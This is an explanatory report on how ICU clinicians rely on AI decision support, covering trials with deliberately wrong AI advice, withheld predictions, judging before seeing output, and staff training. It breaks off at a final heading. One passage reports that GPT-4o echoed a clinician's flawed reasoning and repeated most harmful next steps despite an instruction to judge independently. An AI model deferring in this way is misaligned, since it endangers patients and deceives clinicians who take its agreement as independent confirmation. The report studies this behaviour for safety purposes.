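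Few researchers have asked ICU staff what they want from AI explanations. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held two online group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses from a teaching hospital in Bristol. Much of the discussion was about when a patient is ready to leave intensive care. The participants wanted a short summary first and more detail on request, inside software they already used, because extra clicks and systems distracted them. They also wanted to see trends, since a single value may be normal for one patient and alarming for another. One doctor suggested grouping problems by organ system, as doctors already do when they describe a patient.

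Participants also preferred evidence to instructions. A resident said a list of factors supporting discharge would earn more trust than repeated alerts that patients could be discharged. Another was uncomfortable with the software recommending any action and worried that a list of three options would stop them from thinking of a fourth. Participants also stressed that the record may not contain what they learn at the bedside, such as how ill someone looks or whether a delirious patient needs constant attention.

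These requests came from seven participants, none of them consultants (the most senior doctors), so they are a starting point for design. They don't show which display makes clinicians safer, and the sepsis experiment with 228 physicians found no sign that options produced better decisions than a single recommendation. But the requests fit the broader research, which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) summarises as finding that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking an output easier than accepting it blindly. A discharge tool that shows the last day's oxygen needs beside its suggestion lets a nurse check it in seconds, whereas a chart of how strongly each variable influenced the score gives the nurse something else to interpret.

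### Hiding the wrong outputs

Selective prediction withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong instead of relying on clinicians to recognise them. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe lung injury treated in ICUs), found that physicians tended to be more accurate than the model on images where the model was unsure. A strategy in which the model read each image first and left the uncertain ones to physicians outperformed either alone.

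Studies like this combine decisions that people and models made separately. They assume that a clinician who learns that the model withheld its output will decide as if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states, again using respiratory failure and the same three diagnoses.

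Each clinician read nine vignettes, drawn from 45 real patients, and chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The first three vignettes had no AI predictions. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see only some of them. When the tool withheld a prediction, the second group read that the model "defers to you". Before the first vignette with AI, clinicians in this group had to confirm that this meant the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

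The researchers used the known correct diagnoses, not a measure of the model's uncertainty, to choose which 28 of its 135 predictions to withhold. About 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong, and the researchers included a few correct ones because no real filter would be perfect. A hospital's software would not have the correct diagnoses and would still show errors that the model made with high confidence, so the experiment tests how clinicians respond to withholding under favourable conditions.

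The table gives the results for those 28 predictions. An asterisk marks a significant difference from decisions without AI.

| Outcome | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who did not need it | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Treatment omitted for patients who needed it | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
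| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions caused errors in both directions, because falsely high scores encouraged treatment and falsely low scores discouraged it. Withholding these predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy by returning unnecessary treatment to its level without AI. Clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI, though no more than when they saw the wrong predictions. Missed diagnoses followed the same pattern, but the increase was not significant.

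Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have read the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, despite the check on their understanding. Or the visible scores may have made the conditions they covered come to mind more easily. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may give a diuretic and think less about antibiotics. Participants also rated cases with withheld predictions as slightly harder. The researchers argue that undertreatment may be the worse error in respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can harm a patient with a severe infection.

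The evidence for the benefit has some gaps. The paper compares each group's decisions with and without AI, but reports no direct test of whether 55% differs from 50%. The vignettes without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison. Withholding predictions looks better on diagnostic accuracy, the registered main outcome, because it brought clinicians almost back to their starting accuracy.

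The 28 predictions were also the model's worst. On the other 107, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% among clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% in the withholding group. Weighting the two sets by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with some withheld. A committee that saw only those totals would approve the tool without learning that some patients went untreated.

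Experience with AI may matter. Omitted treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice, compared with 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. Hiding all three scores whenever one is doubtful might remove the misleading contrast between shown and missing scores, but for the 23 patients with a withheld prediction, it would also have removed 41 other predictions, most of them correct.

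### What a committee should ask an interface to demonstrate

An oversight committee should first ask how the intended users perform when the model is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, so good average performance offers little reassurance. The supplier should report separately how often users accept correct outputs, reject incorrect ones, give unnecessary treatment and omit necessary treatment. Each figure should be compared with results from the same kind of clinician working without the tool. The committee should also decide in advance which error it will not allow to increase. For a sepsis or respiratory tool, that would usually be omitted treatment.

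Satisfaction ratings can't replace these measurements. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

If the interface includes explanations, the test should include some false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this by shuffling the reasons attached to suggested insulin doses, having experts remove any that happened to be plausible, and showing the rest to clinicians without warning them. If ICU staff accept suggestions as readily with nonsense reasons as with real ones, the explanations only make the suggestions more persuasive. If the interface withholds predictions, the test should use the same withholding rule as the product and the exact message staff will see,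 and it should include cases in which the model is confident and wrong.

The participants should include night residents and nurses if they will receive the output, and they should work under time pressure with other tasks waiting. The mannequin simulation at Imperial is a good model for the setting, though its doctors had no time pressure.

Few hospitals could run a large enough test alone. Suppose a unit collected 200 decisions about patients who needed treatment, 100 made without the tool and 100 with it, and found the same rise in omissions as Jabbour and colleagues, from 31% to 42%. The margin of error on that 11-point rise would be about 13 points either way, and wider if each clinician made several of the decisions. A test of that size can expose a display that staff badly misread. To rule out a ten-point rise, the committee would need a larger trial, run by the supplier or by several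 hospitals together.

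## Trials of doctors trained in AI and then given wrong advice

A hospital can also train the people who read the display instead of changing it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and his colleagues ran three randomised trials in Pakistan with doctors who had taken a course on using LLMs. The doctors diagnosed general medical vignettes. None of the trials involved ICU patients or treatment that needs hourly adjustment, so they resemble intensive care less than the sepsis experiments do.

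In each trial both groups had taken a course, and they differed only in what the researchers let them use or see afterwards.

| Trial | Doctors | One group had | The other group had | First group's score minus second's, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 | An LLM and conventional resources | Conventional resources only | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Second | 44 | LLM advice, wrong in three of six cases | LLM advice without inserted errors | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
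| Third | 72 | LLM advice, wrong in three of six cases, with warning signals | The same advice without signals | 7.6 (1.4 to 13.9) |

The score is the percentage of available marks a doctor earned on an expert rubric. Doctors earned marks for plausible diagnoses, the findings they listed for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

### What an LLM added for trained doctors

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gave doctors 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Those who could consult GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those using conventional resources. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case. According to LUMS, all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training, including how to recognise AI errors.

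The doctors with and without the LLM had taken the same AI course, so the 27.5-point gain measures the effect of giving trained doctors access to an LLM, not the effect of the training. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the abstract of a talk (Qazi, 2026), nevertheless credits the gain to the "structured AI literacy intervention".

An earlier American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, is a poor substitute for the missing comparison because its doctors scored much higher without an LLM than the Pakistani doctors did. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial involved 50 physicians, and access to an LLM raised the median score only from 74% to 76%. Some researchers suggested that the doctors lacked skill in prompting, which a course could supply. But the Pakistani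 doctors scored 42.6% without an LLM, so the LLM had far more room to help them, whether or not they had taken a course.

The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers or never obtained them. Yet LUMS also reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi says involved signs of serious illness and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Vignettes also favor the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and written down the findings that matter.

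### Wrong advice in three of six cases

For the second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The doctors could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendation for each of six vignettes. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. They were therefore harder to spot than the extreme doses in the mannequin simulation at Imperial.

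Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given partly wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the single most likely diagnosis, the difference was 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. Only three of the six cases contained an inserted error, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest did not see the errors, which would also have reduced the average effect.

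However, a gap of that size need not mean that the advice misled anyone. The comparison group had good advice, so the gap combines the help that the other group lost with any harm that the errors did. Suppose a doctor scores 55% unaided and 85% with good advice. If the advice is wrong and the doctor recognises and ignores every error, the score is still 55%, which is 30 points below the comparison group. Lost help alone could explain the estimated gap on the altered cases, because access to the LLM added almost the same amount, 27.5 points, in the first trial. The vignettes and marking may have differed between the trials, so the match could be a coincidence. But the second trial had no unaided group, so it can't show how far, if at all, the errors lowered doctors' scores below what they would have achieved alone. Qazi's abstract nevertheless describes the 14 points as a drop "relative to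 unassisted physicians".

Other evidence makes real harm likely. In the first experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which measured unaided accuracy, clinicians were 9 to 11 percentage points less accurate with a biased model than without it. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not enable doctors to make up for the tool's errors. Trained doctors remain vulnerable to such errors, so a hospital should not treat a course certificate as proof that someone will catch a wrong output.

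The trial also does not rule out an effect of training. Because every doctor had taken the course, we cannot tell whether untrained doctors would have lost 14 points, 25, or some other number. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course before or after the test, give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice, and include some cases with no advice. They would also have to report separately how often doctors accepted right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice, because a course could simply teach doctors to distrust all advice.

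As in the Imperial simulation, frequent errors gave doctors a reason to stay alert, whereas a tool on a real unit may be right for weeks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that built up trust first. They showed 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Models newer than GPT-4o make fewer mistakes, but doctors may find rarer mistakes harder to catch.

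### Is it automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the name that Qazi and colleagues gave their finding. They argue that the finding reflects the known effect of inaccurate information on reasoning. On this view, a plausible wrong diagnosis worsens a doctor's reasoning whether it comes from ChatGPT, a colleague or the referral letter, so the trial provides no particular evidence about trust in machines.

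The design can't show whether doctors were misled because the advice came from an AI, since both groups read advice from the same source and only its accuracy differed. A test of automation bias would show doctors the same wrong text under two labels, one naming an AI and the other a colleague, and check whether more of them followed it under the AI label. Older research also supports this objection. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study of suggested diagnoses in which physicians were more likely to accept correct ones than to reject incorrect ones. Many people also think LLMs are especially dangerous because they write so fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

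Qazi and colleagues stress that doctors chose whether to consult the LLM. This makes the trial more like ordinary practice, but doctors who chose to read the advice did not necessarily trust it too much.

The objection is therefore right about the cause, but the result is just as worrying for a hospital, because a patient who receives the wrong treatment is no better off if the doctor would also have believed a colleague. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors overrate LLMs, teaching them how often and in what ways LLMs fail should help. If any plausible suggestion distorts their reasoning, facts about AI may do little, and doctors need protection from the suggestion itself. General training against such distortions has also had discouraging results. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, deliberately stopping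 to question a first impression, failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

### Telling doctors which advice to doubt

In the third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct trained doctors' attention to the doubtful cases. All 72 doctors could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a rough guide to how much to trust it in general, and a numerical accuracy rating for each case with a red-to-green traffic light. The case ratings were derived from the average of three LLMs from different families.

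Doctors given this information scored 7.6 points higher. They received both pieces together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The case-specific signal seems more likely, since a general accuracy figure is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The published abstract gives one difference across all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the signals also made doctors reject some good advice. The results also don't show that the signals recovered half of the 14 points lost in the second trial, because the model and the doctors were different and no group in the third trial received error-free advice for comparison.

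The bigger doubt is whether the traffic light would turn red for real errors. The researchers inserted the errors in the trial, so the three other LLMs were not especially likely to make the same ones. But models learn from much the same text, so their own mistakes may fall on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues cite a study by Zöller and colleagues of 2,133 vignettes, in which models' errors differed more from people's errors than from those of other models. If all three checkers share ChatGPT's mistake, the doctor sees a green light on a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light.

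A hospital that wants such a signal should test it on errors its own tool has made. An ICU risk score couldn't simply be checked by three LLMs reading a recommendation. The supplier would need another way to estimate when the score is unreliable, and would have the same problem with confident mistakes as a tool that withholds its doubtful predictions.

### Judging before seeing the output

If a wrong AI suggestion distorts clinicians' reasoning, they could protect themselves by reaching their own judgement before seeing it. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu says that people, including physicians, tended to defer more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. The doctors in the Imperial simulation prescribed before seeing each suggestion, and they stopped most of the unsafe ones. However, the simulation had no group that saw the suggestion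 first, so we can't tell how much the order contributed.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, directly compared consulting AI before answering with consulting it afterwards. They recruited 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave them an hour to work through up to six diagnostic vignettes. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and comment on any disagreements. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and could then revise them.

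Overall scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did. The difference was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect gaps of about ten points or more. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to action.

That result mostly reflects how good the advice was, so it is weak evidence against judging first. The AI alone averaged 87%, and the researchers inserted no errors. As with explanations, when advice is usually correct, an order that makes doctors follow it more often can raise their scores without helping them catch errors. The trial did not separate out the cases where the advice was wrong. A fair test would compare the two orders using advice with deliberate errors, as in the Pakistani trials.

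Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis also gained from it. Their initial answers scored 75%, the trial's baseline for work with conventional resources, and their scores rose by about seven points after they read the analysis, though a second look at the case may account for some of that gain. Their marks for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. A hospital would most want to read those 12 cases, and it could identify them only because the doctors had written down an answer beforehand.

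Letting the clinician go first created another problem, because the model copied the doctor. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses with the doctors' initial ones in 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answers, despite an explicit instruction to analyse the case independently. A doctor may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it is closer to a repetition of the doctor's own answer.

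Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how dangerous it can be when a model echoes a clinician's mistakes. They ran simulations on 61 published cases with 21 configurations of eight models. In some runs, they gave the model the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. This made the model 5.4 points less likely, on average, to list that diagnosis. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model used in the first two Pakistani trials, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated most of the harmful next steps that the imaginary clinician proposed, including 78% of those that expert raters thought could lead to death. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain helped in the three models the team tested this way.

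A simpler precaution is to keep the clinician's opinion from the model until both have given an answer. This can be hard with a tool that uses the medical record. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the model uses antibiotic orders as an input, its high score partly reflects the doctor's suspicion.

Having clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the AI's output also suits some ICU tools better than others. It suits a treatment recommendation, since the doctor can enter a plan for fluids and vasopressors before seeing the model's, and a risk score at the start of a shift, if the nurse first notes which patients seem most worrying. It makes little sense for an alert about a patient nobody was worried about, because the alert is meant to interrupt, and hiding it until someone has filled in a form could delay treatment.

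Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who went first and followed the instructions spent 92 seconds longer on each case, which would add about half an hour to a round of 20 patients. Staff without that time might type whatever answer they expected from the model. For decisions that can wait a few minutes, the evidence gives a hospital some reason to ask for an independent judgement first, mainly because deference is a known risk and the hospital can use the record to see what the tool changed. No trial has yet shown that this order helps ICU staff catch more errors.

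### Counting the errors that clinicians and models share

Even a clinician who always judges independently can't catch an error that he or she would also have made. The October 2026 proposal by Amoei and colleagues is to count such errors before a hospital adopts an LLM. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's output, the model analyses the same information, and reviewers compare both with a reference standard agreed in advance. Their invented example of 1,000 cases works out like this:

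| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

Clinicians working alone make 95 errors, and a clinician who always followed the model would make 75. If clinicians chose the correct answer whenever either they or the model had it, only the 15 shared errors would remain. If they instead gave up their own correct answers when the model was wrong and rejected the model's when they were wrong, they would make 155. The model's accuracy alone can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, since a model that makes 75 errors might share 5 or 50 of them with the clinicians.

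Amoei and colleagues compare the 15 shared errors with the number expected by chance. Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The observed rate of 1.5% is about twice that. Some overlap is expected because some cases are hard for both clinicians and the model.

They suggest that a hospital set a limit in advance on errors shared by clinicians and the model, for example 1.2 times the rate expected from chance, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm. After adoption, clinicians would continue to record their own judgement first, and an independent second clinician would settle disagreements with the model. The hospital would also count shared errors again in samples from practice. A rise could mean that an update had shifted the model's mistakes to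 the cases where clinicians are weakest, or that clinicians had started to defer to the model. Named people would have the power to pause the tool.

The proposal is untested, and by its own calculations a single hospital would struggle to use it as a pass mark. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 1.2 times chance, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of the time, because about seven shared errors are too few to measure precisely. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60% of the time. An ICU that admits 1,000 patients a year would need 20 years to collect that many, and the proposal calls for a new audit after every material version change.

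The reference standard is another obstacle in intensive care. Reviewers can often decide afterwards whether a patient had sepsis, but they can't decide whether a dose of fluid or a vasopressor was right, and even the expert panel in the sepsis experiment often disagreed about doses. Warnings of deterioration are also hard to judge, because a patient who is treated promptly after a correct warning may never deteriorate, which makes the warning look false.

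A smaller version would still be useful. During a silent run, when a model processes live data but staff can't see its output, doctors could record whether they expected each patient to deteriorate. The committee could later read every case that both the doctors and the model had missed. Fifteen such cases would be too few for a reliable rate, but they may be enough to notice a pattern, such as six of the patients being on dialysis.

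## What training intensive care staff need

The doctors in the Pakistani trials had spent 20 hours learning what LLMs can do and how to question their output, yet those given partly wrong advice still scored well below those given sound advice. More teaching about AI may not close that gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. If the source makes little difference, staff need to practise checking advice as well as learn about AI, but the published courses for nurses mostly teach facts about AI.

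### Courses for nurses and what they measured

Alsolamy, Aldirawi and Che Hassan (2026) conclude in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* that AI education helps ICU nurses decide faster and more accurately, but the 34 publications they reviewed can't support that conclusion. Only three report original data: a before-and-after study of a training programme, an evaluation of a simulation, and a qualitative study. The others are 30 reviews or overviews of other work and one study protocol.

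The before-and-after study, by Liaw and colleagues, used AI in a virtual-reality simulation to teach communication between professions. The AI was part of the teaching equipment, so the results can't show whether nurses who learn about AI respond better to a sepsis alert. Alsolamy and colleagues support their claim about faster and more accurate decisions by citing another systematic review and a literature overview, and they give no figures. They acknowledge that original studies are scarce but don't account for this scarcity in their conclusion.

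Studies of AI courses for nursing students have measured knowledge and attitudes, which are the wrong outcomes for this purpose. *Empowering nursing students during AI era* evaluated a ten-session course with 16 questions on knowledge of AI and 34 on acceptance of it. In *Orientation Sessions Regarding Application of Artificial Intelligence in Obstetric Nursing*, the share of students who supported AI in obstetrics and gynaecology rose from 45% to 64% at one Egyptian university and from 40% to 52% at another. Students who become keener on AI may accept more of its wrong outputs as well as more of its right ones. Research on qualified ICU nurses has a similar focus. *Insights Into Factors Affecting Nurses' Knowledge of and Attitudes Toward AI* (Alrashedi, Alderaan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 critical care nurses in Saudi Arabia about their knowledge and attitudes.

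A sepsis course that involved no AI is a better model. Marsack, De Gagne and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of computer-based training and high-fidelity simulation to improve early recognition of sepsis*, trained nurses on a general ward with computer lessons and realistic simulations. The nurses' knowledge and confidence improved, and so did their compliance with sepsis screening at work. The study had no comparison group, so other changes on the ward could account for part of the improvement. An ICU could judge training on an AI tool in the same way, by checking whether nurses carry out the response the hospital expects after an alert.

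### Fellowships, a consensus and three hospital programmes

In *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists*, Deliberato, Tachinardi and Mendonça (2026) propose much longer training for far fewer people. They want ICU leaders to fund one- to two-year fellowships in clinical informatics, the field that connects patient care with hospital information systems. Fellows would study health information systems, decision support, data governance and analytics, data-exchange standards, privacy and security, law and ethics, project management, usability and human factors, organisational change, and research.

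Deliberato and colleagues give an example of what a clinician trained in informatics could do that someone with only a short course could not. Suppose a sepsis model raises too many alerts for patients with chronic kidney disease, and a nurse who notices a run of false alarms starts to ignore them. A clinician trained in informatics could audit the alerts, find the common factor, recalibrate the model and adjust the alerts before staff give up on the tool. The argument is plausible, but the three people making it are informatics specialists themselves, and they offer no comparison of units with and without one. They also concede that most existing programmes predate the spread of AI, so fellows would need extra teaching on it.

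In a 2025 consensus on AI in critical care, 22 experts recommended adding data science and the limits of AI to the core medical curriculum, followed by continuing education for doctors, nurses and allied health professionals. Doctors would learn to judge an output they can't fully explain by asking whether it is plausible, consistent with biology and in line with clinical reasoning. These recommendations are also expert opinion, and this check would catch a gross overdose but miss errors that seem plausible.

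TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* interviews leaders at three American health systems about their current practice. During a pilot, Mayo Clinic asks participating clinicians whether their colleagues would need hands-on training or only a worksheet. Ninety days after introducing a tool, it checks whether individual clinicians are still using it, asks for their opinions during leadership rounds, and looks for patterns in requests for IT help. NYU Langone runs a new tool in the background for months, then shows its alerts to a small group of physicians, who judge whether they are accurate, timely and relevant. It trains the clinicians who will use the tool in detail on how it works. It also holds office hours and sessions in which clinicians try out new models on blinded patient data. Vanderbilt offers practice in a simulated system and places experienced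 users beside their colleagues when a tool goes live.

These are the hospitals' own accounts, with no trial data, and several of their measures count use as success whether or not it was wise. Paul Testa, NYU Langone's chief health informatics officer, says that clinicians dismissed fewer alerts once the first screen showed how much each factor had contributed. Unless the hospital knows how many of the dismissed alerts were wrong, it can't tell whether staff were using the tool better or just obeying it more. Mayo Clinic's count of repeat users also doesn't show whether clinicians used the tool well. The months when a tool runs in the background are more valuable for training, because they can provide real examples of its errors before any affect a patient.

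### General knowledge and knowledge of one tool

Whatever AI tool they use, staff should understand why a model can fail on patients unlike those it learned from, why most alerts for an uncommon event can be false even when the model is fairly accurate, and why fluent text can be wrong. A hospital could teach this once and refresh it occasionally. To know what to do when a particular alert appears, staff also need to know seven things about the tool they are using, shown here for an invented sepsis alert.

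| What staff need to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended patients | Adults in the general ICU, except those on dialysis |
| Inputs | Vital signs, blood results and drug orders from the last 12 hours |
| Threshold | Alerts at a score of 60 out of 100, and about one alert in five is correct |
| Known failures | Scores run high in chronic kidney disease, and the tool often misses sepsis without fever |
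| Required response | The nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes and calls the doctor if worried |
| How to override | The doctor picks a reason from a short list, and the alert returns if the patient gets worse |
| How to report a fault | Phone the named ICU lead by day or the number on the screen at night |

The figures in such a table can change what staff do. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset et al., 2025) reports that an independent evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. A nurse who has heard only that the tool detects sepsis early may be reassured when a patient triggers no alert, even though the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases in that evaluation.

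Staff also need training in the required response to an alert. Hadweh and colleagues describe a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins, in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Response times were not assigned at random, so the patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways. But an alert can help a patient only if someone acts on it, and staff can't do that reliably if their training covers the model but not the response.

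### What each role requires

No study seems to have compared curricula for different ICU roles, so the divisions below are based on experts' lists and on the kinds of error found in experiments.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Bose, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists interpreting outputs, recognising abnormal data and understanding a system's limits as skills nurses need. Bedside nurses are especially well placed to recognise abnormal data because they take or check many of the measurements a model uses. If someone lowers the bed and leaves the blood-pressure sensor where it was, the reading falls although the patient hasn't changed. A nurse can see the cause, which isn't in the data the model receives. Bedside nurses also need a firm rule that they can call the doctor about a patient who worries them, even when the tool has raised no alert.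 Nurses who review alerts for other units, as some do at Duke, need further training.

Doctors in training need to form their own assessment before they see the tool's output, because they are still acquiring the judgement that the output might replace. They also need permission to call a senior colleague without first proving the tool wrong. Two junior doctors in the Imperial simulation gave way on unsafe suggestions when the nurse challenged them. Trainees who rotate between hospitals need training on the local tool each time, since two units can run the same model with different thresholds and expect different responses from staff.

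Consultants take the call when a junior doctor and the tool disagree, so they must know how the tool has performed on their unit and which patients it handles badly. Asking for the junior doctor's own view before the tool's recommendation is a useful habit. Consultants also need to practise on wrong outputs, since wrong suggestions often misled even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Deliberato and colleagues want every ICU to be able to call on an informatics expert, but they don't expect every intensivist to become one.

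Committee members need less bedside practice and more statistics. They should be able to interpret sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration separately, ask for them by patient group, and notice when a supplier has reported only an average. Deliberato and colleagues suggest that intensivists help to judge how sensitive the data are, how much harm the application could do, and whether it informs a decision, drives it or makes it. They also suggest that, where no specialist is available, hospitals start with an ICU informatics subcommittee, co-chaired by an intensivist, to review and approve AI projects.

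### A session with planted errors

Staff can practise catching errors only on cases where the trainers know the output is wrong. A silent run is the best source of such cases. Trainers could add others, such as a low blood pressure caused by a misplaced sensor, a score for a patient the tool was not meant for, or a vasopressor dose that is somewhat too high.

They should also include patients who deteriorate without any alert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with AI support. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people look less carefully where a machine has flagged nothing.

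In the session, each trainee would read a case, write down an assessment, see the AI's output, decide what to do and give a reason. A few extra cases without output would show how well the trainee does unaided. At the typical pace of the physicians in the online sepsis experiment, 40 cases would take about 70 minutes. Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt told TechTarget that people in a simulation have set the time aside and aren't being paged, unlike clinicians on a real shift. Trainers should therefore interrupt trainees with phone calls and other patients' alarms. Afterwards, the trainers would review every wrong output and point out what could have revealed the error.

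Suppose a trainee sees 40 outputs, of which 30 are right and 10 are wrong, with these results:

| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | 27 | 3 |
| **Output wrong** | 6 | 4 |

The trainee accepted 27 of the 30 correct outputs, or 90%, which looks excellent on its own, but also accepted six of the ten wrong ones, a 60% failure to catch errors. This failure is also hard to see in the combined score. The trainee handled 31 of the 40 outputs correctly, or 77.5%, while someone who accepted every output without reading it would score 75%. The trainee's checking produced a net gain of only one correct decision, because the trainee caught four errors but rejected three correct outputs.

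A second trainee might follow 21 of the right outputs and one of the wrong ones. This trainee would score 30, one lower than the first, despite catching nine of the ten errors. If the wrong outputs are drug doses that could kill, the second trainee is probably safer. If the outputs are sepsis warnings, rejecting nine correct ones could delay treatment for nine patients, and the first trainee may be safer. The committee should decide the acceptable rate for each kind of error before the session. Trainers should also score what the trainee does after rejecting an output, since a doctor can refuse a bad dose and then choose another bad one.

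Ten wrong outputs are too few to grade an individual trainee. Someone who catches four of the ten might catch anywhere from about 12% to 74% over many more cases. Pooled results are more reliable because 20 trainees would make 200 decisions on wrong outputs, enough to reveal a kind of error that the whole unit misses.

The mix of correct and wrong outputs in a training session also has to suit the tool. For a tool that recommends treatments, one wrong output in four may be reasonable. If only one alert in five is correct, as with the hypothetical sepsis tool, most alerts in the session should be false, and trainees must find the few patients who need help without dismissing every alert out of fatigue.

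Researchers have often used planted errors to measure how clinicians behave, but no one has tested whether practising on them makes ICU staff better at catching new errors, or for how long. This training is more promising than a lecture because staff rehearse the skill the hospital wants and get a score for it. A hospital that adopts it should hold back some cases and test staff on them months later to see whether any improvement has lasted.

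### Retraining after an update

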